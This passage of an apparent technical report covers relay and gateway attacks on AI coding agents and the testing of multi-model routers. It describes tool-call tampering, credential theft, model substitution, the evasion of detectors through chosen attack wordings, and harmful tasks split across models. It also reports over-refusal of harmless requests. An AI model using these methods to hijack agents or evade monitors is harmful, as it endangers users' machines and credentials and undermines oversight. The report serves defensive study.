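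| Led to use of a planted Amazon cloud key | 0 | 17 |
| Emptied a planted Ethereum wallet | 0 | 1 |

Two of the free relays hid their injections. One injected nothing during the first 50 requests. The other injected only when the agent was running without human approval on a project written in Rust or Go. A short test would have cleared both, and other relays may have had triggers that the researchers did not set off. The counts are therefore minimums, also because a relay that copied credentials and kept them for later would have gone undetected.

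These figures come from the cheap end of the market. Most of the relays came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and most of the free ones are built on one of two open-source templates. The study didn't cover company-run or invitation-only gateways, and it mentions OpenRouter and LiteLLM but didn't test them.

The figures are also weak evidence on whether paid relays are safer than free ones. One of the 28 paid relays was injecting, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 18%. None of the paid relays led to the use of a planted cloud key, but if they did so as often as the free ones (17 in 400), a sample of 28 would contain no cases about 30% of the time.

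Liu and colleagues also showed that an honest relay can pass traffic to a stranger. They set up poorly secured decoy relays, and other people's relays began sending customers' requests through them. The decoys processed about 2 billion tokens and exposed 99 credentials across 440 sessions of OpenAI's Codex. In 401 of those sessions, the agent was already running commands without asking its user, so an attacker operating the decoys could have run code on those users' machines by changing a single tool call.

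### Comparing relays with the official models

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, tested 20 relays that sold access to GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. Ten charged less than the official price, and the rest charged the same or more. For each model, Wu and colleagues chose 25 questions that the official version answered reliably and that at least two of three cheaper models usually missed. They asked each question five times through the relay and through the official API, and flagged relays whose accuracy differed significantly from the official API's on at least one model.

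Wu and colleagues flagged seven of the ten low-price relays and two of the ten others. If price made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time, so the link with price is suggestive but not established. They had also enlarged the sample after seeing early results from low-price relays.

The flagged relays had accuracy gaps of very different sizes. On one relay, Claude Opus 5 got 41% of answers right, compared with 100% through the official API. Another relay was flagged for getting 94% right, compared with 99% through the official API.

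When Wu and colleagues repeated the tests 11 to 18 days later, six relays were flagged again, three were no longer flagged and two were newly flagged. On one relay, GPT-6 Astra had trailed the official version by 24 percentage points and now trailed by 3. On another, which charged the official price and had matched the official answers, it now trailed by 25 points. A customer who tests a relay once therefore learns little about what it will deliver next month.

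For one short question, the official API counted 36 input tokens, while three relays counted about 4,400, most of them *cached*, meaning that the provider had already processed the text and charges less for it. The extra tokens could come from a hidden instruction added to every request, or from altered counting. Wu and colleagues could check the account balance at one of these relays and found that it had charged for the extra tokens. At that relay's listed prices, the extra tokens made the input for the question about 17 times as expensive, though it still cost less than a tenth of a cent.

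### Why different answers don't prove a different model

Model substitution would explain many of these results. The relay that fell 25 points behind sometimes answered that certain recent events had not yet happened and sometimes answered the same questions correctly, as would happen if it sent some requests to a model with older knowledge.

A relay can change a model's answers without changing the model. It can add instructions, reduce the reasoning effort, return stored answers or refuse more often. In an early trial through the official API, Claude Opus 5 got 6 of 40 answers right when Wu and colleagues told it to say so if it didn't know, and 20 right after they removed that instruction. One flagged relay appeared to wrap every request in instructions meant for a coding assistant, which added about 59,500 input tokens. Another was flagged in the second round only because it refused 29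 of 135 harmless requests. When Wu and colleagues excluded refusals, the difference disappeared.

A relay can also substitute models and still pass the test. To measure how much substitution the test would catch, Wu and colleagues mixed official answers with answers from cheaper models and ran the test 1,000 times on each mixture. The figures show how often the test flagged each mixture.

| Advertised model, and what replaced it | 10% of answers replaced | 25% | 50% | 100% |
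|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, replaced by Claude Haiku 4.5 | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra, replaced by Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra, replaced by GPT-6 Luna | 0% | 4% | 78% | 100% |

A relay could send a quarter of its GPT-6 Astra requests to the cheaper GPT-6 Luna and almost never be caught. In practice, the test is probably weaker than it appears in the table, because Wu and colleagues picked the questions using answers from the same cheaper models.

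For security, undisclosed substitution means that a customer's requests can reach models the customer has never heard of. The study measured knowledge and reasoning, so it doesn't show whether the flagged relays were also easier to jailbreak.

### Why one study found injections and the other did not

Wu and colleagues also sent programming and installation requests to the relays and checked 3,332 responses for malicious packages, commands and web addresses. They found no confirmed injections. If the responses were independent, the rate of detectable injections would be below 0.09% of responses, with 95% confidence.

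However, whether a relay injects code depends mainly on who runs it, so the number of relays tested matters more than the number of responses. Liu and colleagues found that 2.1% of the relays in their study injected code. If the same rate applied to the relays Wu and colleagues tested, a sample of 20 would contain no injecting relay about two times in three.

Wu and colleagues also had less reason to expect injections. They chose relays with English-language sites that took credit cards or PayPal, while most of the other sample came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities. The researchers sent separate questions that contained no secrets, and they never ran the responses. These requests would not have triggered a relay that acts only when it detects an unsupervised agent or a password worth stealing.

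Some relays returned tool calls that the customer had forbidden. Many requests listed a dummy tool and told the model not to use any tools. In the first round, four relays returned calls to the dummy tool anyway, 24 from one relay and six from the other three combined. The official APIs returned none, and the relays returned none in the second round. Since the dummy tool did nothing, these calls look more like faulty translation between API formats, or a model failing to follow the setting, than an attack. They still show that a customer can't rely on the relay to enforce a restriction on tools.

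### Coding agents behind a dishonest relay

Liu and colleagues built a malicious relay and measured what happened to agents that used it, which counting such relays doesn't show. Altered tool calls reached four coding agents in a valid form at least 99.6% of the time, but a permission prompt could still have stopped the agents from running them.

Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, followed the attack through to what the agent did. They wrote 400 malicious injections and tested Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode with four kinds of tampering:

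- replacing the provider's answer with one that contains only a malicious tool call;
- leaving the answer intact and adding a malicious call at the end;
- inserting the call and having a language model rewrite the explanation to match it;
- generating a new answer word by word, using a blend of what the model would normally write and what it would write if told to include the malicious call.

Without added defences, none of the agents stopped any kind of tampering, so an attacker needs more than the crudest kind only if someone is reading the agent's output. The last kind also requires the model's next-token probabilities, which are easier to get from an open model than from a commercial one.

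The 0% result is less surprising than it seems, because these agents are built to carry out the tool calls they receive and can't check where a call came from. Unlike prompt injection, tampering by a relay doesn't depend on the model making a mistake.

### Break-ins at honest gateways

A company that runs its own gateway does not have to trust an outside operator, but its gateway then holds its keys for every provider in one place. In April 2026, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer disclosed a serious flaw in the company's gateway software (Dholakia and Jaffer, in *Security Update*). GitHub's *GHSA-R75F-5X8P-QVMC* (2026), the security advisory for the flaw, explains that affected versions checked each customer's key by inserting its text directly into a database command. Someone without an account could therefore send a "key" containing database commands to read, and possibly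 change, the stored data, and so gain access to the credentials that the gateway managed.

The flaw affected versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6, and LiteLLM had fixed it before publishing the advisory on 24 April. By 8 May, it was on the US government's list of vulnerabilities known to be exploited, according to CIRCL's *CVE-2026-42208* (2026). Dholakia and Jaffer note that the damage depends on how an operator set up the gateway and whether outsiders could reach it. They advise operators of exposed gateways to check their database records as well as upgrade.

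OSV's *CVE-2026-84377* (2026) describes a later flaw in the LiteLLM gateway. Any customer with a valid login could include connection settings in a request and make the gateway send its provider keys to an address the customer chose. LiteLLM had failed to check settings that included the lists of models and fallbacks.

Attackers have also tampered with the software itself. In March 2026, two LiteLLM releases contained malware that ran automatically and collected passwords and keys. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* attributes the compromise to dependency confusion, in which a program downloads an attacker's package instead of the intended one. But GitHub's *GHSA-5mg7-485q-xm76* (2026) traces it to an access token leaked through Trivy, a compromised security tool.

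Attacks on gateways continued into the autumn. *InferD* (2026) describes a decoy LiteLLM gateway that received programs designed to collect credentials from cloud services and password stores. The programs would have returned the stolen data inside the gateway's normal response, so an operator who watched only for unusual outgoing connections would have missed the theft. The decoy didn't run the programs, so it is unknown whether they would have worked on a real gateway.

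### What each remedy can stop

The three main remedies protect against different threats. Providers can sign their responses, relays can run on hardware that customers can verify, and customers' own software can check tool calls.

| Problem | Signed provider responses | Verified relay hardware | Checks by the customer's software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relay rewrites a tool call | Customer can detect it | Prevents it | Block obvious cases |
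| Relay copies passwords | No protection | Prevents it | Help only by keeping passwords out of requests |
| Relay substitutes another model | Customer can detect it if the signature covers the model's name | Prevents it if the provider is honest | Can raise suspicion |
| Relay returns a forbidden tool call | Can show whether the provider sent it | Prevents the relay from adding it | Block it |

Liu and colleagues propose that the provider sign the model's name, the tool call with its arguments, the reason the answer ended, and a random number that the customer sent with the request. The customer's software would check the signature before running anything. Because the signature would cover the model's name, the customer could also tell a provider's disclosed safety fallback from a relay's secret substitution. Crosley reports that Liu and colleagues knew of no major provider that offered this.

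If the provider signs only the answer, the relay could change the question and the answer would still carry a valid signature. The signature must therefore also cover the request as the provider received it. The customer's software must also reject unsigned answers, or a relay could remove the signature, as in a protocol downgrade.

**Verified hardware.** Xie and colleagues built AEGIS, a relay that needs no help from providers. It handles readable text only inside an *enclave*, a part of the processor that the computer's owner can't look into or alter. The enclave produces a signed fingerprint of the program it is running, and the customer's software sends the request only if this matches the fingerprint of the published code. The relay's operator manages accounts and billing but sees only encrypted text.

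The code that customers have to trust is 851 lines long, and AEGIS adds about 6 milliseconds to each request. In tests, it blocked all four types of attack that Liu and colleagues described. A matching fingerprint proves only which program is running, so someone still has to check that the program is safe. Xie and colleagues suggest that customers' coding agents could do this. When the researchers planted ten violations in the code, one agent found eight and another found all ten.

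AEGIS doesn't protect against a dishonest provider. Xie and colleagues also exclude physical and side-channel attacks that extract secrets from the hardware. The operator still sees the length and timing of messages and chooses which provider account to use.

AEGIS forwards requests unchanged, which is the larger difficulty for systems that combine several models. A router that chooses a model by reading the request needs the readable text, so it would also have to run inside the enclave. That would add a classifier, and perhaps a second language model, to the code that customers must check.

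Neither remedy works unless someone adopts it, and the operator of a dishonest relay won't want to. *Toward Trustworthy LLM Router Ecosystems* argues that defences must suit the interests of users, relay operators and providers, and proposes introducing them in stages that each bring an immediate benefit. Large customers could help by refusing to use relays that can't be verified.

The simplest check that customers can add to their software today is to reject any tool call that the request didn't allow. This would have stopped every forbidden call that Wu and colleagues saw, but it doesn't catch a relay that alters a call to a permitted tool, such as the one that runs commands.

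Liu and colleagues tested a filter that allows downloads only from approved sites and installs only approved packages. Crosley reports that it blocked all 1,000 malicious commands in the test and wrongly blocked 1% of harmless ones. The filter failed every time against an attacker who knew about it and put the malicious file on an approved site. A detector that flagged unusual commands caught 89% of plain injections but only about half of the disguised ones, and raised false alarms on 6.7% of harmless commands.

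Fu and colleagues likewise found that lists of approved commands and review by a language model reduced the attacks but didn't stop them all. The reviewing model needs its own connection to a provider, because a relay that handles its traffic could rewrite its verdict.

The filter must block commands even when it breaks down. According to Crosley, a checking program in Claude Code that crashes or times out doesn't block the tool call. If the user has also turned off approval prompts, the agent runs the command unchecked.

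## Why each model and each path needs its own tests

Even an uncompromised gateway passes attacks on to whichever model it selects, and models differ widely in how often those attacks succeed. Tests of the whole product rarely reach the models it seldom uses, which may be the ones an attacker would target. Testing each model alone misses other faults, such as a safeguard that is lost when the system switches models, or a harmful task that two models complete together.

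### How much models differ

In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) compared 15 proprietary models from five companies. They work for Cisco, which sells AI security and so benefits from evidence that models need outside protection. They sent each model 2,006 *single-turn* attacks, each consisting of one prompt, and ran a total of 6,986 *multi-turn* attacks across all the models. In a multi-turn attack, the attacker adapts to the model's replies, for instance by rephrasing a refused request, taking on a persona or escalating gradually. The table gives the attack success rates for seven of the 15 models.

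| Model | Single-turn attacks | Multi-turn attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% |

Which model is weakest depends on the attack. Suppose a router chose between GPT-5.4 and Nova 2 Lite. Single prompts worked 12 times as often against Nova 2 Lite as against GPT-5.4, but multi-turn attacks worked three times as often against GPT-5.4. An attacker would therefore prefer Nova 2 Lite for a single prompt and GPT-5.4 for a longer conversation.

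Smaller models weren't reliably more vulnerable than larger ones in the same family. Multi-turn attacks succeeded 12.2% of the time against GPT-5.4 Mini and 12.6% against GPT-5.4 Nano, about half the rate against GPT-5.4. The difference is probably real, although each model was tested in only about 97 conversations, with several attacks in each. Even if all the attacks in a conversation succeeded or failed together, the 12.5-point gap between GPT-5.4 and Mini would have a 95% margin of error of about 11 points.

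Turning on reasoning for Grok 4.1 Fast cut multi-turn success by 44.83 points. A product that adjusts reasoning to the request therefore needs separate tests of each setting, even if every answer comes from the same model.

Conley and Chang tested the models without the instructions, filters and routing of a finished product. They deliberately included prompts that were known to work well, and they counted profanity along with far more dangerous content, so the rates don't predict how often real attacks succeed. They took the success labels from Cisco's existing data and don't explain how people or software assigned them. The single-turn and multi-turn attacks seem to cover different topics, so comparing models within a column is safer than attributing the gap between columns to conversation length.

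Models within a single product can also differ widely. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives separate jailbreak results for the two main models behind ChatGPT's router. On requests about non-violent crime, known jailbreaks drew unsafe answers 6.6% of the time from the fast model and 0.5% from the reasoning model. For requests about violence, the rates were 5.2% and 0.1%. These results support one premise of Adversa's disputed report, that a request diverted to the fast model was more likely to succeed, but they don't show that anyone diverted a request through its wording.

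The mini version of the reasoning model did slightly better than the full one on biology, avoiding unsafe answers to 93.6% of difficult prompts written by specialists, compared with 92.1% for the full model. An operator can't tell from a model's size or name whether it needs attention.

### What tests of the whole product miss

Suppose a product sends 2% of requests to one of its models, and the operator runs 1,000 attacks through the product as a customer would. About 20 of them reach that model. If all 20 fail, the model's true failure rate could still be high. The 95% upper limit is the rate p at which 20 attacks would all fail only 5% of the time:

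(1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 13.9%.

If the operator sends 1,000 attacks straight to the model and all of them fail, the same calculation gives a limit of 0.3%.

| Model's share of requests | Attacks that reach it in 1,000 end-to-end tests | Upper limit if all of them fail | End-to-end tests needed to bring the limit down to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 1.5% | 1,500 |
| 2% | 20 | 13.9% | 15,000 |
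| 0.1% | 1 | 95% | 300,000 |

A fallback that runs only during outages gets no tests at all unless an outage happens while the operator is testing.

An accurate failure rate for the whole product can still mislead. Suppose one model handles 2% of requests, and none of 1,000 test attacks succeeds. The operator can put the product's overall failure rate below 0.3%, provided attackers' requests are spread across the models as the test requests were. The rare model has little effect on that rate, and only about 20 of the attacks reached it. An attacker who can steer every request to that model faces its own failure rate, which could be as high as about 14%. If it fell for 5% of attacks and the other models for none, there would still be a 37% chance of seeing no failures in the test.

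The router also determines which 20 attacks the rare model receives. If it sends only short, simple requests to a small model, tests run through the router will never try a long, elaborate jailbreak on that model, though an attacker might find a way to get one there.

These limits assume that the test attacks are independent and resemble the real ones. A thousand rewordings of one jailbreak are little better than a single test. Even a perfect score on a fixed set of attacks is weak evidence that the model will withstand an attacker who studies it and invents a new one, so direct tests need people or programs that adapt their attacks to the model's responses.

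### Testing a router that is meant to improve safety

Some routers try to send each request to the model least likely to answer it harmfully. Researchers test whether this helps by comparing the router with the simplest alternative, using the best single model for every request. Bhatti and Vaddina found that the result can depend on when the researcher picks that model.

An operator who wants to use a single model has to choose it before deployment, using past results. At least one major routing benchmark instead compares routers with the single model that scored best on the test data, which nobody could have known in advance. This favours the single model, because the router has to work without those test results.

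To measure the effect, Bhatti and Vaddina used published results for 44 models on 393 harmful requests in seven categories. They trained the router on some categories and tested it on others to simulate attackers switching to a new type of request. The table gives the share of requests that received a harmful answer.

| Models to choose from | Single model picked with hindsight | Single model picked beforehand | Router |
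|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.7% | 23.0% | 22.3% |
| 5 | 6.5% | 16.2% | 13.9% |
| 44 | 0% | 11.3% | 8.2% |

The router did better than every model picked before the test, but worse than those picked after seeing the results. In each group of test requests, at least one of the 44 models happened to give no harmful answers, so picking afterwards produced a perfect score that no router could beat.

The distortion depends on how much the requests change. When Bhatti and Vaddina split the requests at random, so that training and test requests came from the same categories, hindsight improved the single model's result by only 0.3 to 3.0 points, compared with 4.3 to 11.3 points here. They found a large effect in only one of the seven safety test collections they examined, and even there it depended on which automated judge was used. They counted an answer as harmful if either of two judges did. With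 one of those judges alone, the advantage of hindsight in the 44-model pool fell from 11.3 points to 1.2.

The router's small win is also weaker evidence for routing than it looks. When the request types changed, the tuned router nearly always sent every request in a test group to the same model, so it was mostly another way of picking one model for the whole group.

For agents, the possible gain was smaller still. On AgentDojo, a set of tasks in which agents encounter planted instructions, a router that always chose the best model for each task would have reduced the share of successful attacks by at most two percentage points. One setup already resisted nearly all of the attacks, so a router could add little. AgentDojo therefore can't show how useful a router would be with several models that each have different weaknesses, which the paper calls the main gap in its evidence. The two-point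 limit also doesn't apply to a system that changes models partway through a task, after the planted text has appeared.

Of the 44 models, the one that gave the fewest harmful answers also refused harmless requests at 1.62 times the median rate. A test that contains only attacks would not detect those refusals, and a model that refused everything would pass it.

The choice of judge also affects comparisons between models. The two judges disagreed on about 17% of the answers and on which model was safest. An operator who tests one model with one judge and its fallback with another may mistake a difference between the judges for a difference between the models.

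### A good detector can sit in a bad system

The fallback calculation described earlier used logs of agents that sometimes remarked on a planted instruction when they read it. A natural way to test such a system is to measure how often the agent makes these remarks, and Bhatti and Vaddina found a serious weakness on that measure. An attacker who knew that GPT-5.4 was running and used that knowledge to choose among existing attack wordings cut the share of attacks the model remarked on from 22.6% to 3.0%.

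Yet the same choice of wording lowered the system's overall harm with one set of fallback models and raised it with another. An operator who tested only the detection rate would know that the attack worked on the detector, but not whether it made the product safer or more dangerous.

The calculation assumed that a fallback would behave as it had in separate runs on the same task, but the fallback might behave differently if the first model had already taken some action.

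Bhatti and Vaddina also looked at four policies meant to limit an agent's actions, such as asking the user for confirmation or blocking network access. Each had a perfect record over 130 runs, but only ten of the matching runs without a policy gave any information about whether it had helped. With so few, the true success rate of the attacks could be as high as 31%. The logs also contain no sign that any software enforced the policies. The agents may have declined to act because they had read the rules, and a different model on the same path might not follow them.

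### Harm that single-model tests cannot reveal

Even if every model passes its own tests, an attacker may be able to split a harmful task into steps and give each step to a model that will do it. Jones and colleagues (2024), who reported the 43% success rate for insecure code described earlier, also tested whether splitting the task was enough by itself. Llama 2 70B, the weaker model in the best-known pair, succeeded only 3.3% of the time when it had to do every step, so most of the gain came from using two models.

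The paper reports similar gains for harmful images, scripts and manipulative posts. For some tasks, the weak model chose the split itself. It generated harmless tasks related to the harmful one, the strong model solved them, and the weak model used the solutions as examples. The strong model never received a harmful request, so testing how well it refuses them would not have exposed the problem.

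Changing the strong model in that pair made little difference. Replacing Claude 3 Opus with Haiku, the cheapest of the three Claude 3 models, lowered the success rate only from 43% to 39%, which is within the margin of error. Replacing Llama 2 70B with the 13B version lowered it to 4%. Upgrading a product's cheap model could therefore create a risk that neither model poses alone. Jones and colleagues recommend testing combinations for as long as a model is in use, because any new release could supply an ability that the other model lacks.

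These experiments used models that are now old, but researchers still study the problem. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) describes a benchmark that gives agents each harmful task in two forms, once as a whole and once as a series of harmless-looking steps. The testers clear the conversation between steps so that the agent can't connect them. They compare how often the agent refuses and how often it completes the entire task in each form. Operators could adapt this design by sending the steps to different models. If each subagent in a system sees only its own part of the work, the whole request might never reach any of them.

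A monitor that reads the whole sequence of requests might catch an attack split across several of them. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) describes one such monitor from the DecomposedHarm project. After each new request, a small model reads everything the user has asked so far and estimates the probability of harmful intent, and the system stops once the estimate passes a threshold. Across ten models tested as monitors, a small one with well-designed instructions did better than reasoning models at a fraction of the cost. In a product with several models, the monitor would have to read the requests before the router divides them up. It would still miss an attacker who did one of the steps on another company's product.

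### What developers report and what official guidance asks for

A *system card* is a developer's report on a model's abilities, risks and safety tests. System cards differ in how thoroughly they cover a product's less prominent models.

The GPT-5 system card names four models in ChatGPT, an even smaller one for developers, and a "pro" setting that does extra computation in parallel. It concentrates on the two main models. An appendix reports tests of the three smaller models for disallowed content, jailbreaks and image inputs, but no results for prompt injection. Many people could reach a mini model just by using up their ChatGPT limit.

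OpenAI didn't repeat its safety tests for the pro setting because it considered the results for the ordinary reasoning model a strong guide. This may be right, since extra parallel computation is a smaller change than turning reasoning off. But given how one setting affected Grok, a few hundred direct tests would have been an easy way to check.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 covers one model under two sets of safeguards and states which set each test used. It also has a section on the impact of fallback behaviour, so Anthropic now assesses the switch to a fallback too. The card lists as a blind spot that its main behavioural tests only approximate multi-agent systems, by having the investigating model play the other agents.

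System cards can also go out of date when a safeguard changes. When Anthropic replaced Fable 5's hidden limits on frontier-model development with a visible fallback, it had to revise descriptions throughout the card, and it also removed a footnote about how models behaved under the old safeguard.

Official guidance is more general. According to Conley and Chang, the risk framework from NIST, the US standards institute, and its companion document on generative AI both call for adversarial testing. The EU's AI Act will require robustness and cybersecurity testing for high-risk systems from December 2027. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, lists prompt injection among the main risks for LLM applications. Conley and Chang criticise the NIST and EU texts for not specifying whether tests should use single prompts or whole conversations. On their account, an operator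 could meet the call for adversarial testing by sending single prompts to its main model.

The UK AI Security Institute's most relevant advice is in the manual for its testing software, described earlier. The institute has also tested models and their safeguards together. It found that OpenAI's monitor caught several jailbreaks that had worked on GPT-5's reasoning model, but that one jailbreak got past every layer.

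### A test plan

Suppose the contract assistant has a router that chooses between a large and a small model, a substitute model from another company for outages, and a less capable model for requests that a safety classifier flags. A *path* is the route a request takes through these parts, including the instructions, filters and tools that apply along the way.

| Test | How to run it | Faults it can reveal |
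|---|---|---|
| Each model directly | Skip the router and send the same attacks to all four models, at every reasoning setting in use | A model that is easier to jailbreak or hijack |
| Each forced path | Trigger every kind of switch on purpose | Missing instructions, skipped filters, permissions that should have ended |
| The selection rule | Log the chosen model for ordinary, harmful and manipulated requests | Harmful requests that go to a weak model, with or without a trigger |
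| The whole product | Let attackers use it as customers do, and plant text in files it reads | Faults that appear only when the parts work together |
| Retests | Repeat after any change to a model, rule, instruction, tool or provider | Faults that the change introduced |

The direct tests should use the instructions and tools that each model has in the product, because these affect the result. Anthropic found that the safety instructions in its own app improved Mythos 5.1's handling of harmful requests. The operator should run each attack both with the shared filters on and with them off, to see what would happen if an attacker got past them. The attacks should include long conversations and planted instructions as well as single prompts. The test set also needs harmless requests, to check whether the model refuses too often.

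The operator can force the system onto each path by switching off the first model, sending a document too long for it, using up the rate limit on a test account, or returning a fake error of each type that the gateway recognises. Some tests should change models mid-conversation, after the first model has written part of a plan or opened a file. Each time, the tester checks which model answered, what text it received and which tools it could use. The tester must also confirm that a refusal from one model doesn't send the request to another with fewer restrictions.

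The model that receives requests flagged by the safety classifier needs a test set with many harmful requests, because the classifier sends it a larger share of them. The test set for a model that takes over during an outage should resemble the traffic of the model it replaces.

To test the selection rule, the tester first measures where harmful requests go when nobody interferes. The tester then adds triggers aimed at each model in turn, and counts both the requests that move as intended and those that move the wrong way. Some triggers should be in the attached contract, since the supplier could put them there. If the operator claims that the router improves safety, the tester should compare it with a single model picked before the test, using request types that weren't in the router's training data.

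The results of the direct tests predict the result for the whole product. Suppose attacks succeed 1% of the time on the models that receive 98% of requests and 12% of the time on the one that receives the rest. The expected rate is

0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 12% = 1.22%.

If 1,000 attacks on the whole product produce about 12 successes, the parts seem to behave as they did separately. If they produce 40, something else is wrong, perhaps a path that skips a filter or a router that sends the weak model a larger share of attacks than of ordinary traffic. To estimate how often a deliberate attacker could succeed, the operator can also replace the ordinary traffic shares with the shares that attackers managed to send to each model in the router tests.

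This kind of prediction doesn't cover tasks split between models. For those tasks, testers need to attack the whole product in several steps and judge the combined result.

### What should trigger a retest

OpenAI retested when it replaced the models behind ChatGPT's router with GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking. It published new baseline safety results for both, although their safeguards were largely the same as before. A newer model may not be safer in every respect. For example, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

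Changes that keep the same model name can matter as much as replacing the model. A new routing threshold changes which requests each model receives, and a new tool lets a hijacked model take more actions. Some model swaps happen without the operator's involvement, as when Microsoft changed its router's default pool. Running a small set of tests against each path every day can catch some of these changes, provided the log records which model answered.

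Small test sets also cause false alarms. Conley and Chang suggest holding back a release if the success rate of any of the most effective types of attack rises by more than three percentage points. They chose three points because the margin of error on each model's overall single-turn result was at most 2.11. But that margin applies to all 2,006 prompts, and any one type of attack uses far fewer. Suppose a type has 100 prompts and a 30% success rate. If the results before and after the release were independent, chance alone would produce a rise of more than three points about three times in ten. Reducing the margin of error on the difference between the two results to three points would take about 1,800 prompts for each release. A sensible compromise is to run more tests after a small rise and hold the release only if the rise persists.

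### Keeping the cost down

Simple automated tests of each model and path are inexpensive. At the prices Elbakoury and colleagues assumed, a test with 2,000 tokens of input and 500 of output costs 2.5 cents on a top model and a tenth of a cent on a small one. A thousand direct tests would cost about $25 on the top model and $1 on the small one, before the cost of grading the answers.

Agent tasks are more expensive. A thousand tasks that each read 200,000 tokens would cost at least $1,000 on the top model. Skilled attackers cost even more. OpenAI hired 19 people with biology training to look for jailbreaks in GPT-5's reasoning model. They spent about 380 hours in total and reported 46 jailbreaks. OpenAI judged that only three of these contained information of practical use for a weapon, or one for more than every 120 hours of work.

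The number of combinations also grows quickly. Four models with two reasoning settings, three types of attack and two sets of permissions make 48 combinations. At 300 tests each, a full round takes 14,400 tests.

An operator who can't run every test should start with the paths that an attacker can reach on purpose and where a successful attack would do the most damage. A path's share of traffic is a poor guide to its priority. In the contract assistant, the outage substitute may handle one request in a thousand, but if it can send email and an outsider can trigger the switch, skilled testers should attack it before a busy model that can only search public documents. The operator should also test a path to an untested model from a new provider before one where only a minor setting differs.

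Removing models reduces testing more than careful scheduling does. If the assistant used two models, each with one reasoning setting, the 48 combinations would fall to 12 and the 14,400 tests to 3,600. Operators who use a large commercial router can get a similar reduction by approving a few models and blocking the rest. They should test before they choose, because the cheapest model may be the most resistant to attack. A smaller pool also leaves fewer substitutes during an outage, though returning an error message is sometimes safer than switching to another model.

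Shared checks on actions, such as blocking email to unknown addresses, make security depend less on each model. In the AgentDojo results that Bhatti and Vaddina examined, the strongest defence cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o from 47.7% to 6.8%, and defences generally made more difference than the choice of model. They recommend that a system outside the agent enforce limits on its actions, but they did not test such a system.

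A shared check needs thorough testing because an attack that gets past it works on every path. Testers also have to confirm that every path goes through the check, including the paths used by retry buttons and background jobs. After that, a low-risk path may need only the automated tests, which frees skilled red-teamers to work on the check and on the models with the most dangerous permissions.
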